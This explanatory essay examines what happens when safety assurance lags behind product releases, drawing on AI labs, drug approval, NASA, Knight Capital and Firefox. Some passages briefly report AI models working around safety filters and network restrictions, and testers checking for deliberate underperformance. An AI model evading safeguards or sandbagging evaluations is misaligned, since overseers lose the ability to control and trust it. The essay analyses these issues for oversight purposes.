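# When development outpaces safety checks: what organisations do in the gap

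## What an assurance cycle is and how a backlog forms

Companies that make medicines, trading systems, software or artificial intelligence (AI) usually keep changing their products after the first version. Before each version goes into use, someone has to gather and judge the evidence that it is safe enough for that use. This work is called assurance.

The assurance cycle is the time from the start of assurance work on one version to a usable conclusion. The iteration cycle is the time between one version and the next. An organisation has an assurance gap when its assurance cycle is longer than its iteration cycle and it moves versions forward before their checks are complete. A drug company whose trials take six years while its chemists propose a new compound every month has no gap, as long as the compounds wait for their trials to finish.

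Internal deployment, the use of an AI model by a lab's own staff, often starts before the model is released, so a safety check that finishes on release day comes too late for that early use. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters. The company described these cases in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A system card is a document in which a lab reports a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release.

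### Slow checks, checks without an answer, and checks nobody runs

A version can go forward without a safety result because the check is still running, because it finished but was inconclusive, or because nobody ran it. These cases have different remedies, but outsiders can rarely tell which one they are looking at.

When a check is slow but can still find the answer, more staff or more patience will fix it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a slow check at OpenAI, where AI agents got around network restrictions in internal training and security tests. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit two months later, in July.

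In an evaluation from June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI agents can do, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. METR could not set one, because Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried before could solve. Extra weeks on the same tests would not have helped. METR relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic to judge that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It wrote that a more confident judgement would need more evaluations and information as well as more time. Anthropic had a similar result with Mythos 5.1. In a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic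 classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

Organisations also decide to skip some checks. Anthropic may leave out its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, on the grounds that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This may well be a sensible use of scarce experts. But a skipped study will never produce a result, so readers of the safety documents need to know whether a missing result is delayed or the study was skipped.

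### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a new model arrives every four weeks and one team needs six weeks to review each. The team reviews the models in order, without breaks. Model number *n* arrives in week 4(*n* − 1) and its review ends in week 6*n*, so the delay from arrival to the end of the review is 6*n* − 4(*n* − 1), or 2*n* + 4 weeks. The delay grows by two weeks with each new model.

| Model | Arrives (week) | Review ends (week) | Delay (weeks) | Newer models by then |
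|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 30 | 14 | 3 |
| 9 | 32 | 54 | 22 | 5 |
| 13 | 48 | 78 | 30 | 7 |

By the thirteenth review the team is working hard, and perhaps working well, on a product that seven others have replaced.

Hiring a second team of the same speed stops the backlog from growing. Two teams finish two reviews every six weeks, which is more than enough to keep up with new models, and every delay stays at six weeks. But each review still ends two weeks after the next model has appeared, so the assurance gap remains even without a backlog. Alternatively, the single team could always review the newest model next and skip any older ones still waiting. Delays would then never exceed eight weeks, but every third model would go unreviewed.

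In that example the team plainly lacks capacity. Delay can become serious well before that point, as the simplest result in queueing theory shows:

mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of reviews the team could finish in a month if it always had work, and the arrival rate is the number of versions that come in each month. Time in the system includes both waiting and review. With capacity for 10 reviews a month and 8 arrivals, the mean time in the system is 1/(10 − 8), or half a month. With 9.5 arrivals, it is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two months. Arrivals have risen by less than a fifth, but the mean time has quadrupled, even though the team can still keep up on average. In both cases the average review takes a tenth of a month, and the rest of the time is spent waiting.

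Queues form below capacity because versions come in bunches, some reviews turn out to be hard, and the hours a team loses in a quiet week cannot be saved for a busy one. A team with slack clears each bunch before the next arrives, but a team at 95% of capacity is usually still working through the last one. The formula assumes a particular kind of randomness in both arrivals and review times, a single team, and a long steady run, and no real review office matches it closely. If versions arrived at regular intervals and every review took the same time, no queue would form below capacity, so the shape of the curve matters more than the exact figures. Above capacity, the formula stops applying because no steady average exists, and the delay grows for as long as versions keep coming.

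### What the checks look like in other industries

Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the maker. The company tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals, then in a small group of people to learn about safety and dose. Larger groups follow, and then final trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration then examines the file, which can take most of a year. Before a trial, investigators write down what result will count as success. The compound also stays the same from the first trial to the last, so the evidence applies to the drug the company will sell.

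Banks and trading firms use mathematical models to price loans, estimate losses or place orders. Before a model is used, staff who did not build it are supposed to question its assumptions, run it on past data, compare its predictions with what happened and set limits on its use. Past data covers many ordinary days but few crises, which is when a bad model does the most damage. Staff also review the model again later because markets change. An outside supervisor oversees the firm, with powers that range from sending a letter to withdrawing a licence, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

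Software companies have the shortest assurance cycles of the three. A developer proposes a change, automated tests run on it within minutes, a colleague reads the code, and the company sends the new version to a small share of its users while engineers watch for errors. Some firms do this many times a day. The method works less well where harm is slow to appear or impossible to undo, because it depends on the company finding faults quickly and being able to restore the old version.

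AI labs build and update their models much as software companies do, but some of the safety questions they have to answer look more like those in a drug trial.

### Why tests for dangerous capabilities take time

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give serious help with catastrophic harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or runaway automation of AI research. Most leading labs tie these tests to a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's framework has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It reaches the higher level if it can substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

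Anthropic used several methods for Mythos 5.1, some much faster than others. Automated tests are quick. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Establishing what these scores mean outside the tests is harder. Anthropic plans to retire a third automated test, on evading the screening of DNA orders, partly because its grading can pass designs that would not work biologically.

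The slower methods need people. In expert red teaming, specialists in biology and chemistry work with the model on a harmful scenario and then rate how much it helped, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insight that a world-leading expert might give). Two of the chemists judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In an uplift trial, testers measure how much better people perform with the model's help. A related exercise paired five biologists with doctorates with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts then graded the plans. Someone has to recruit and brief these people, and reconcile their scores when they disagree.

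Even a careful exercise can leave readers unsure what would have counted as a bad result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from 16-hour exercises with the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher level for biology, but complained that nobody had made clear what number would have put it there. Drug investigators avoid this problem by fixing the pass mark in advance.

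Much of the remaining time goes on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a test does not understate its abilities. Low scores are less conclusive than high ones, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, given it poor tools, or run into its training to refuse. Anthropic found that refusals were lowering some scores, so it used a version of Mythos 5.1 without the safeguards for the expert exercises and several automated tests. Even that version occasionally refused, and it was an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of a model during development), which may differ from the released model.

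Testers also have to consider that a model might underperform on purpose. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of this and asked OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. Such checks add work before testers can believe a low score, even though they don't make the test harder for the model.

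Existing tests also become too easy as models improve. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so it had to build longer ones. The following month it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that fifty new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task to set the human standard, would need at least 3,200 hours of specialist labour and could easily cost more than a million dollars, before counting the cost of writing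 the tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Progress in the models therefore makes them more expensive to check while also bringing the next model closer.

### How quickly the models arrived in 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards for general use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Opus 5, a cheaper model, followed in late July. Axios counted it as the company's fourth Claude 5 release in less than two months (*Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5*, 2026). Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November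 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The second version of Mythos came out twelve weeks after the first, and the third just under ten weeks after the second. If Opus 5.5 is included, the shortest interval between releases that autumn was three weeks, not much more than the ten business days of access METR (2026) had to test Opus 5.5. Work on successive models also overlapped. METR (2026) dates its observations of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, the day after Opus 5.5 came out and almost seven weeks before Mythos 5.2 did.

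Google moved faster still. It released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the date on Kavukcuoglu's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, counted it as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

Some releases are small updates rather than new generations. Neon scored one point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis' index, and its main attraction was a lower price. A small change may need only a small check. Release dates also measure only the iteration cycle. Establishing an assurance gap requires knowing how long the checks take as well, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish build times and check times side by side.

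### Review debt

Those authors do not think that checking must always be quicker than building. They see no natural threshold at which the ratio becomes dangerous, since the length of a review does not determine its quality. They worry instead about review debt, which is the set of unresolved questions about one version that an organisation carries into the training or release of the next. In their account, a lab takes on this debt when it trains or deploys a new generation before it has assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and capability changes from the previous one well enough to decide responsibly on the next step.

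Review debt can build up without a backlog. The team in the example above could finish every review on schedule and still build up debt if the reviews kept ending in "inconclusive" and the next model went ahead regardless. Anthropic's result on influence campaigns would become debt if a successor went forward before anyone had either settled the question or openly accepted the uncertainty. Rosenbacke and colleagues allow for such acceptance, provided the lab has said beforehand what must be complete before the next step. Without such a rule, it is hard to tell whether the lab has deliberately accepted the uncertainty or just stopped looking into the question.

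The backlog can also grow because later models may inherit faults from earlier ones. Anthropic lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material for Mythos 5.1. If one of those models had a fault that no reviewer found, the data it generated could be one way the fault reaches a successor. The successor's reviewers would then have a harder question to answer than the one earlier reviewers left open.

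### What an organisation can do about it

Some responses change the arrival rate or the service rate in the queueing formula. A hold is a decision to stop development, release or growth until specified checks are complete, and it lowers the arrival rate. Automation and better methods raise the service rate by making checks faster. Shorter reviews also raise it, but they may be shorter because they cover less.

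An organisation can also send fewer versions through the full process. It can argue that a new version needs less testing because it resembles one already assessed (an equivalence claim), and reuse the evidence from that assessment. Or it can sort changes by risk and give some of them a quicker or lighter review through a formal route called a fast track.

An organisation can also release the product while the safety checks continue. It may promise to provide confirmatory evidence after release, or it may release the product in stages, starting with a small group and widening access as evidence accumulates. If managers choose none of these options, the staff who face the backlog tend to find their own shortcuts.

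## Informal shortcuts: what staff do when checks exceed capacity

When managers set a release date without adding reviewers, the reviewers have to work out how to meet it. They may stay late, and often they also check less than the rules require. These shortcuts take at least five forms.

### Five ways of departing from a rule

Suppose a software company requires two engineers to read every change in full before release.

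Staff cut corners when they knowingly skip part of a required check to save time. At this company, the second engineer skims the first page of a long change and signs off on the whole thing. Whole firms can also cut corners, as two UK digital banks did when they took on customers they had agreed with their regulator not to accept.

A workaround is an unofficial way to get the result a procedure is meant to produce. If the second reader is on holiday and the release software accepts nobody else, another engineer may read the whole change and sign in under the absent colleague's name. The change gets its second reading, but the company's records name the wrong reader. In practice, people often mix workarounds with corner-cutting. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a firm that introduced a new product development process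 while demanding 50% more output within two years. An engineer there said staff had worked around the new system: "We had a due date and we did whatever it took to hit it."

In an approved waiver, someone with authority permits an exception, usually in writing and for a particular case. For example, the head of engineering might allow a single reviewer for Friday's release because the change only corrects spelling. The decision may be poor, but it leaves a record, so others can count the exceptions and see what followed.

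Normalisation of deviance is the process by which a group gradually accepts what it once treated as a warning or a breach. For example, after forty releases with only one reader and no trouble, engineers regard one reader as the standard and stop asking for waivers, because they no longer see this as an exception.

Decoupling means keeping a formal rule for appearances while doing the work differently. The company still describes its two-reader rule to customers and collects two signatures for every change, but no manager checks whether both signers read the change. This differs from normalisation, where engineers would say that one reader is enough, because the company still officially requires two.

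Sociologists have used the concept of decoupling since the 1970s to explain organisations such as schools and hospitals, whose results are hard to measure. These organisations depend on outsiders' trust, which they earn partly by having the procedures outsiders expect. But general procedures often fit particular cases badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Managers therefore inspect lightly and leave staff to sort things out among themselves, and everyone assumes good faith. Departing from procedure in this way need not be fraud. The safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) points out in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that civil servants can go on strike simply by following the rules. In a safety office, though, light inspection makes it unlikely that anyone will notice when a check has stopped working.

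### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a booster rocket joint. Engineers had known for years that gas was eroding these seals.

Each time the engineers found damage after a flight, they followed much the same steps. They officially acknowledged it as a possible danger, studied it and officially accepted the remaining risk, and the shuttle flew again. They judged any new damage against the level they had accepted last time, so the standard shifted a little with each round, from conservative in 1977 to very risky by 1986. One repair was an extra layer of heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster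 Became a Case Study*. The repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the evidence was confusing at the time. When a flight with little or no damage followed a bad one, engineers thought they had solved the problem. They attributed the most unusual damage to circumstances unlikely to recur, and came to see damage that appeared on flight after flight as normal. NASA held a formal, adversarial review with four tiers before each launch, but the senior reviewers relied on the project engineers for information and ended up ratifying the engineers' judgement.

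The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more of the blame on individual managers. It found that flights had continued despite the erosion without any record of waivers, and that managers had kept problems to themselves. Vaughan disagrees that managers hid the problem, since everyone at the agency knew of the erosion and its history. According to The Field Guide, an online guide to safety research, she found in her 1996 book on the launch decision that nobody had broken the rules or knowingly risked lives. On her account, enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have helped much, because the staff believed that by following them they had done everything possible.

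Engineers often revise a standard as they gain experience, and often rightly. NASA's revisions were unsafe because, as the commission found, neither the agency nor its contractor understood why the seals were eroding. Without an explanation, 24 successful launches were weak evidence that the twenty-fifth would be safe. Capacity also mattered, because NASA had cut its safety staff while its flight rate rose. It still stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it did not delay them to thoroughly analyse a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

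In 2003 a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Over the preceding years, NASA had also come to accept foam damage. Vaughan found nearly the same organisational causes in both accidents. Her two cases show how organisations can come to accept a fault, but not how often they do so without harm.

### How less effort becomes the standard

Standards can also fall simply because staff have too much to do. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, studied this among staff processing loan orders at a UK bank's lending centres. They built a mathematical model of how the centres delivered their service and fitted it to the bank using statistical estimates, archival data, interviews and observation.

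Staff with more orders than they could handle worked longer hours and spent less time on each order, but they cut the time per order more readily. The model also includes a standard for how long an order should take. When staff spent less time than the standard, it gradually fell, and it hardly recovered when the pressure eased. A temporary shortage of staff could therefore lower quality permanently.

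In an invented example, a centre receives 100 orders a day and expects staff to spend an hour on each, so it needs 100 hours of work a day. Several people leave, which reduces the available time to 85 hours, and staff now spend 51 minutes on each order. Every order still goes out on time, so managers conclude that 51 minutes is enough and do not replace the people who left. In the next busy week, staff cut the time per order below 51 minutes.

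Oliva and Sterman argue that services are prone to this partly because their quality is intangible. The quality of safety reviews is intangible too, since a careful review and a hasty one can both end in "approved", and the reader cannot easily tell how many hours went into either. But loan processing differs from safety work, and a model fitted to one bank is not evidence of how fast review standards fall elsewhere.

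### The capability trap

Besides giving less attention to their immediate tasks, as the bank's staff did, overloaded staff can save time by neglecting the work that keeps them productive, such as training, maintenance and documentation. Repenning and Sterman call the result the capability trap. They drew the idea from more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors and telecommunications.

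The trap starts with a real gain, because a supervisor who postpones machine maintenance immediately gets more output from the running machines and saves the cost of maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the "grace period". Later the machines start to fail, output drops, and the supervisor has even less time for maintenance. In their simulations, a team that puts all its effort into current work does better at first and then worse. A team that invests in improvement does worse before it does better, and the early losses tempt managers to give up.

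The same thing can happen to a review office. Suppose the office has 400 staff hours a week and spends 80 of them updating its automated tests and training new reviewers. Each review takes eight hours, so the remaining 320 hours cover 40 reviews a week. When a backlog appears, the office moves all 400 hours to reviews and finishes 50 a week. But if the neglected tests and missing training make each review 2% slower every week, the office is back below 40 reviews by week twelve and down to about 30 after half a year. The 2% is invented, but a slower decline would only delay the drop.

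Managers have trouble spotting the trap because the shortcuts make their decisions look good. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who needs six more productive hours a week from each employee and pressures staff to find them. Employees gain two of the hours by taking shorter breaks and spending less time idle. They take the other four from training and improvement without the manager noticing. The manager concludes that pressure produced six hours of extra effort, three times the real amount, and will probably apply pressure again.

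Staff make this worse when they hide what they have dropped. At one firm in the study, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's defects would be found first. Such interviews are good evidence that the pattern exists, but they are less useful for estimating how common it is.

### Drift across a whole organisation

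In Rasmussen's model, which covers many departments at once, people at work have a good deal of freedom within three limits. The firm fails if costs are too high, staff cannot cope if the workload is too heavy, and there is an accident if the work becomes too careless. Management pushes everyone away from the cost limit by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from the workload limit by finding easier ways to do the job. Both bring the organisation closer to an accident, even though nobody has decided to accept more risk.

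Hazardous operations usually have several safeguards, so that no single failure causes a disaster. Rasmussen noticed that this also hides the drift, because when staff breach one safeguard, nothing visible happens as long as the others hold. Whether a shortcut is safe therefore depends on what other departments are doing, which the person taking it usually can't know. He traces the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about harbour berths, cargo loads, passenger numbers and crew working patterns that people in separate parts of the system had made to save time or money.

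He also gives a reason to be careful with accident reports. People rarely follow procedures to the letter, so investigators can nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, even though the same rule may have been broken on many days when nothing went wrong.

Rasmussen thought safety campaigns help only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them. A review office could do this by showing the hours each review took beside the hours planned, so that staff would at least notice the standard slipping.

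### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software release that no second person had checked. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code to take part. Knight sent its orders to the market through a system that ran on eight servers. Technicians began installing the new code on them in stages on 27 July, but one technician missed the eighth server. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

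Power Peg originally stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted the shares and never retested the function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started sending orders and did not stop. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Before the opening, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

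Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, although other groups in the firm had written procedures for their own code. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the losses.

Knight's technicians did not, strictly speaking, cut a corner, because the firm had never set a rule for them to break. The SEC does not attribute the missed server to overwork or lack of time, although the deadline was fixed and the regulator had approved the exchange's programme only four weeks before it began. The case shows what a missing check can cost, but it is weak evidence that backlogs cause checks to go missing.

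Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders to the market.

### When AI writes code faster than people can read it

AI coding tools have given many software teams more changes than they can comfortably read. Google's DORA research programme, which surveys people who build software, reported in 2025 that teams using more AI delivered changes faster but had less stable releases, with more failures and unplanned repair work. This is a correlation in survey answers, so it does not show that less thorough review caused the failures, but it is what one would expect if teams were writing code faster without checking it faster.

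A team at OpenAI went much further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal software product for which the company's Codex agents wrote all the code, including the tests, in what the team estimates was a tenth of the usual time. Lopopolo reports that the product passed a million lines in five months, while the team grew from three engineers to seven, and that each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) a day.

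A million lines in five months is more than 9,000 for every working day. If a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour, one day's output takes over 30 hours to read, or more than four hours for each of seven engineers. The team chose not to do this. It let as few checks as possible block a change, and over time agents reviewed almost all of one another's work, according to notes on the project by the blog bra1ndump. Engineers focused on fixed rules for how parts of the program could depend on each other, and automated checks enforced those rules on every change.

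Lopopolo defends the light checks by arguing that when agents produce far more than people have the attention to review, waiting for a person sets the work back more than correcting a mistake afterwards. The product's users were OpenAI's own staff and a group of outside testers, so mistakes probably did fairly little harm. If one agent reviews another's work and both run on the same model, they may miss the same faults.

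Others who read the post were more cautious about copying its approach. ai-playbooks' *Harness engineering* recommends that small or slow-moving projects borrow the automated rules but keep human review and stricter checks, because they lack the scale and budget the approach assumes. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a response on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues for directing human attention to where it matters most rather than trying to remove it. Amazon reportedly tightened its sign-off rules for code changes in 2026 after a series of outages. This suggests that Amazon no longer thought its mistakes had minor consequences, though it does not prove that AI-written code was at fault.

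### When a light check makes sense

The cost argument is a good one as far as it goes, and simple arithmetic shows how far that is. Let *c* be the cost of a check, including the delay. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a fault the check would catch, *R* the cost of repairing that fault after release, and *H* the harm it does before somebody stops it. Skipping the check saves money on average when

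*c* > *p*(*R* + *H*)

Suppose a check costs $200, 2% of changes have a fault it would catch, and each fault costs $1,000 in repairs and harm. The expected cost of skipping the check is $20, so the team should skip it and fix faults as they appear. If a fault could instead cost $460 million, as one did at Knight, skipping the check is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is below about one in 2.3 million. Few teams know their error rates that precisely.

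*H* can be large even when the old software can be restored. Knight could remove its code within minutes but could not undo the trades, and its attempt to restore the old version made things worse. The harm also grows the longer a fault goes unnoticed. OpenAI's engineers needed two months to understand the unauthorised traffic from their AI agents, so even a quick repair would have come late. Repairs also take more work if other people build on the faulty version in the meantime.

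The formula compares averages, which are a poor guide for a firm that one loss could ruin. It also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A team that skips a check saves time, but customers or bystanders may suffer much of the harm, as other traders did when Knight's orders moved share prices.

When the queue is long, each check adds more delay, so a team can justify lighter checks for changes whose expected harm is small. Staff are also less tempted to skip quicker checks, such as running only the automated tests that a change is likely to fail. But the length of the queue doesn't show whether *p* and *H* are small, and a team that stops checking altogether loses one of its main ways of estimating *p*.

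## Doing the same review in less time

Managers can also speed up a review openly, by giving the same specialists less time to run the same tests and sign the same forms. The effect depends on how reviewers used the old schedule. A two-week limit may do no harm if the file used to sit in a tray for three of its four weeks. But if a reviewer used the fourth week to rerun a test that had given an odd result, the limit removes the rerun, and the finished report may look the same without it.

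### Drug reviews before a deadline

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviews and hire more reviewers with the money. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications by a deadline. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, or within six for drugs it considered a priority. No law compels the FDA to meet these deadlines, but it has a strong reason to try because Congress has to renew the fees every five years.

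In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that after the law came in, approvals bunched in the last weeks before the deadline. In the figures as first published, drugs approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

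Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, disputed the data in a letter to the same journal a few months later. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected errors in their dataset but maintained that approvals just before the deadline had more safety problems. After that exchange, the original odds ratios are best read as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

Drugs whose reviews run up to the deadline may also have been riskier to begin with, because a worrying side effect raises questions that take months to answer. If so, hard cases would cluster at the deadline without the deadline making anyone's judgement worse. The comparison group helps to test this, since it included drugs approved after the agency had missed its deadline, and many of those were probably hard cases too. But the agency can also miss a deadline for routine reasons, such as a late factory inspection,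 so the comparison doesn't settle whether the deadline itself affects judgement.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from the FDA's advisory committees, the panels of outside experts it consults on difficult drugs, also suggested that deadlines hinder deliberation late in a review, when the reviewers have read the file and are arguing about what it means. That would explain how a deadline could do harm even if nobody skips a step, though there is less evidence for this than for the pile-up.

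*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tracks 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third of them (71) later had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. These events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its review deadline, but less than half as frequent among drugs that it reviewed in under 200 days.

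That last result suggests that short reviews are not dangerous in themselves. The quickest reviews were presumably quick because the files were easy. The problem may instead lie with files that were still in dispute at the deadline, and the average length of a review is a poor guide to how many of those there were. This evidence is not experimental, since drugs were not randomly assigned to deadlines. But two groups of researchers found the same association in partly different sets of drugs, so it is less likely to be an accident of one dataset.

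### What patients gained from the speed

A slow review also harms people who would have benefited from the drug in the meantime. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh the benefits of faster review against its harms. They estimated that faster reviews under the user-fee law were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to producers and consumers together, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the losses from drugs that companies submitted in the law's first decade and later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 life-years, which they called an extreme upper bound.

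Subtracting the highest loss from the lowest gain still leaves a net gain of 84,000 life-years from faster review. But the gains and losses aren't directly comparable, because the gains are money converted into life-years at $100,000 each, not a count of patients who lived longer. The losses also exclude any harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, a much larger group than the withdrawn drugs in the study by Downing and colleagues. The law also paid for more reviewers, so the gains don't come only from the same people working faster.

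Overall withdrawal rates are also somewhat reassuring. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002, in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, that about 3.1% of drugs approved in the seven years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with about 3.5% in the eight years after it. So the FDA cut more than a year from its average review without a large rise in the most visible kind of failure, though it may have made some bad decisions near the deadline as a result. For a manager, the practical lesson would be to keep the faster schedule but let unresolved files run past it.

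### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The drug studies compare different drugs, so it is unclear whether the risky ones were simply slower. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) compared the same reviewers at the US patent office before and after they lost time. An examiner there gets about 19 hours on average to read an application, search for earlier inventions and write up a decision. A typical promotion cuts that time by about a tenth.

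Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions that left them less time per application. The examiners then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents appeared to be of below-average quality. Promotion also brings more experience and less supervision, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of time. But experience presumably makes examiners better at finding earlier inventions, and the researchers accounted for it. This is the best available evidence that a review gets worse when examiners have less time, even if its formal requirements stay the same.

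The examiners' errors also leaned predictably towards granting patents. Under US law an applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse it. Finding that reason takes hours of searching, so an examiner who runs out of time grants the patent. Drug law puts the burden on the company, and an FDA reviewer with unanswered questions can in principle refuse approval. Tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models are closer to patent review, because the tester has to find the capability, and a lab may read a failure to find it as a sign that the model lacks it.

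### How testing changed when Firefox sped up

In 2011 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, went from releasing a major version roughly once a year to releasing one every six weeks. Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues (2015) studied how this affected testing in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*. They analysed the results of 312,502 runs of 1,547 tests, most performed by hand, covering five major releases on the old schedule and nine on the new one. They also checked their interpretation with a Mozilla test engineer.

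The testers narrowed the old programme to fit six weeks, and went deeper into the features and recurring faults they considered riskiest. Testing became more continuous, with smaller peaks just before a release. Mozilla also found it harder to build up a large community of volunteer testers, and the set of tests became less varied, which reduces the chance of finding faults where nobody expected them.

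It is less clear whether users suffered. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012) compared Firefox versions from before and after the move to faster releases. They did not find significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the program tended to crash sooner after a user started it.

Six weeks of work on Firefox changed less code than a year's work, so each release needed less testing. Developers also had a list of every line they had changed and could aim their tests at those changes. A lab that has retrained a language model has no such list, and the model's behaviour may have changed in areas nobody meant to alter.

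### Shorter testing at OpenAI

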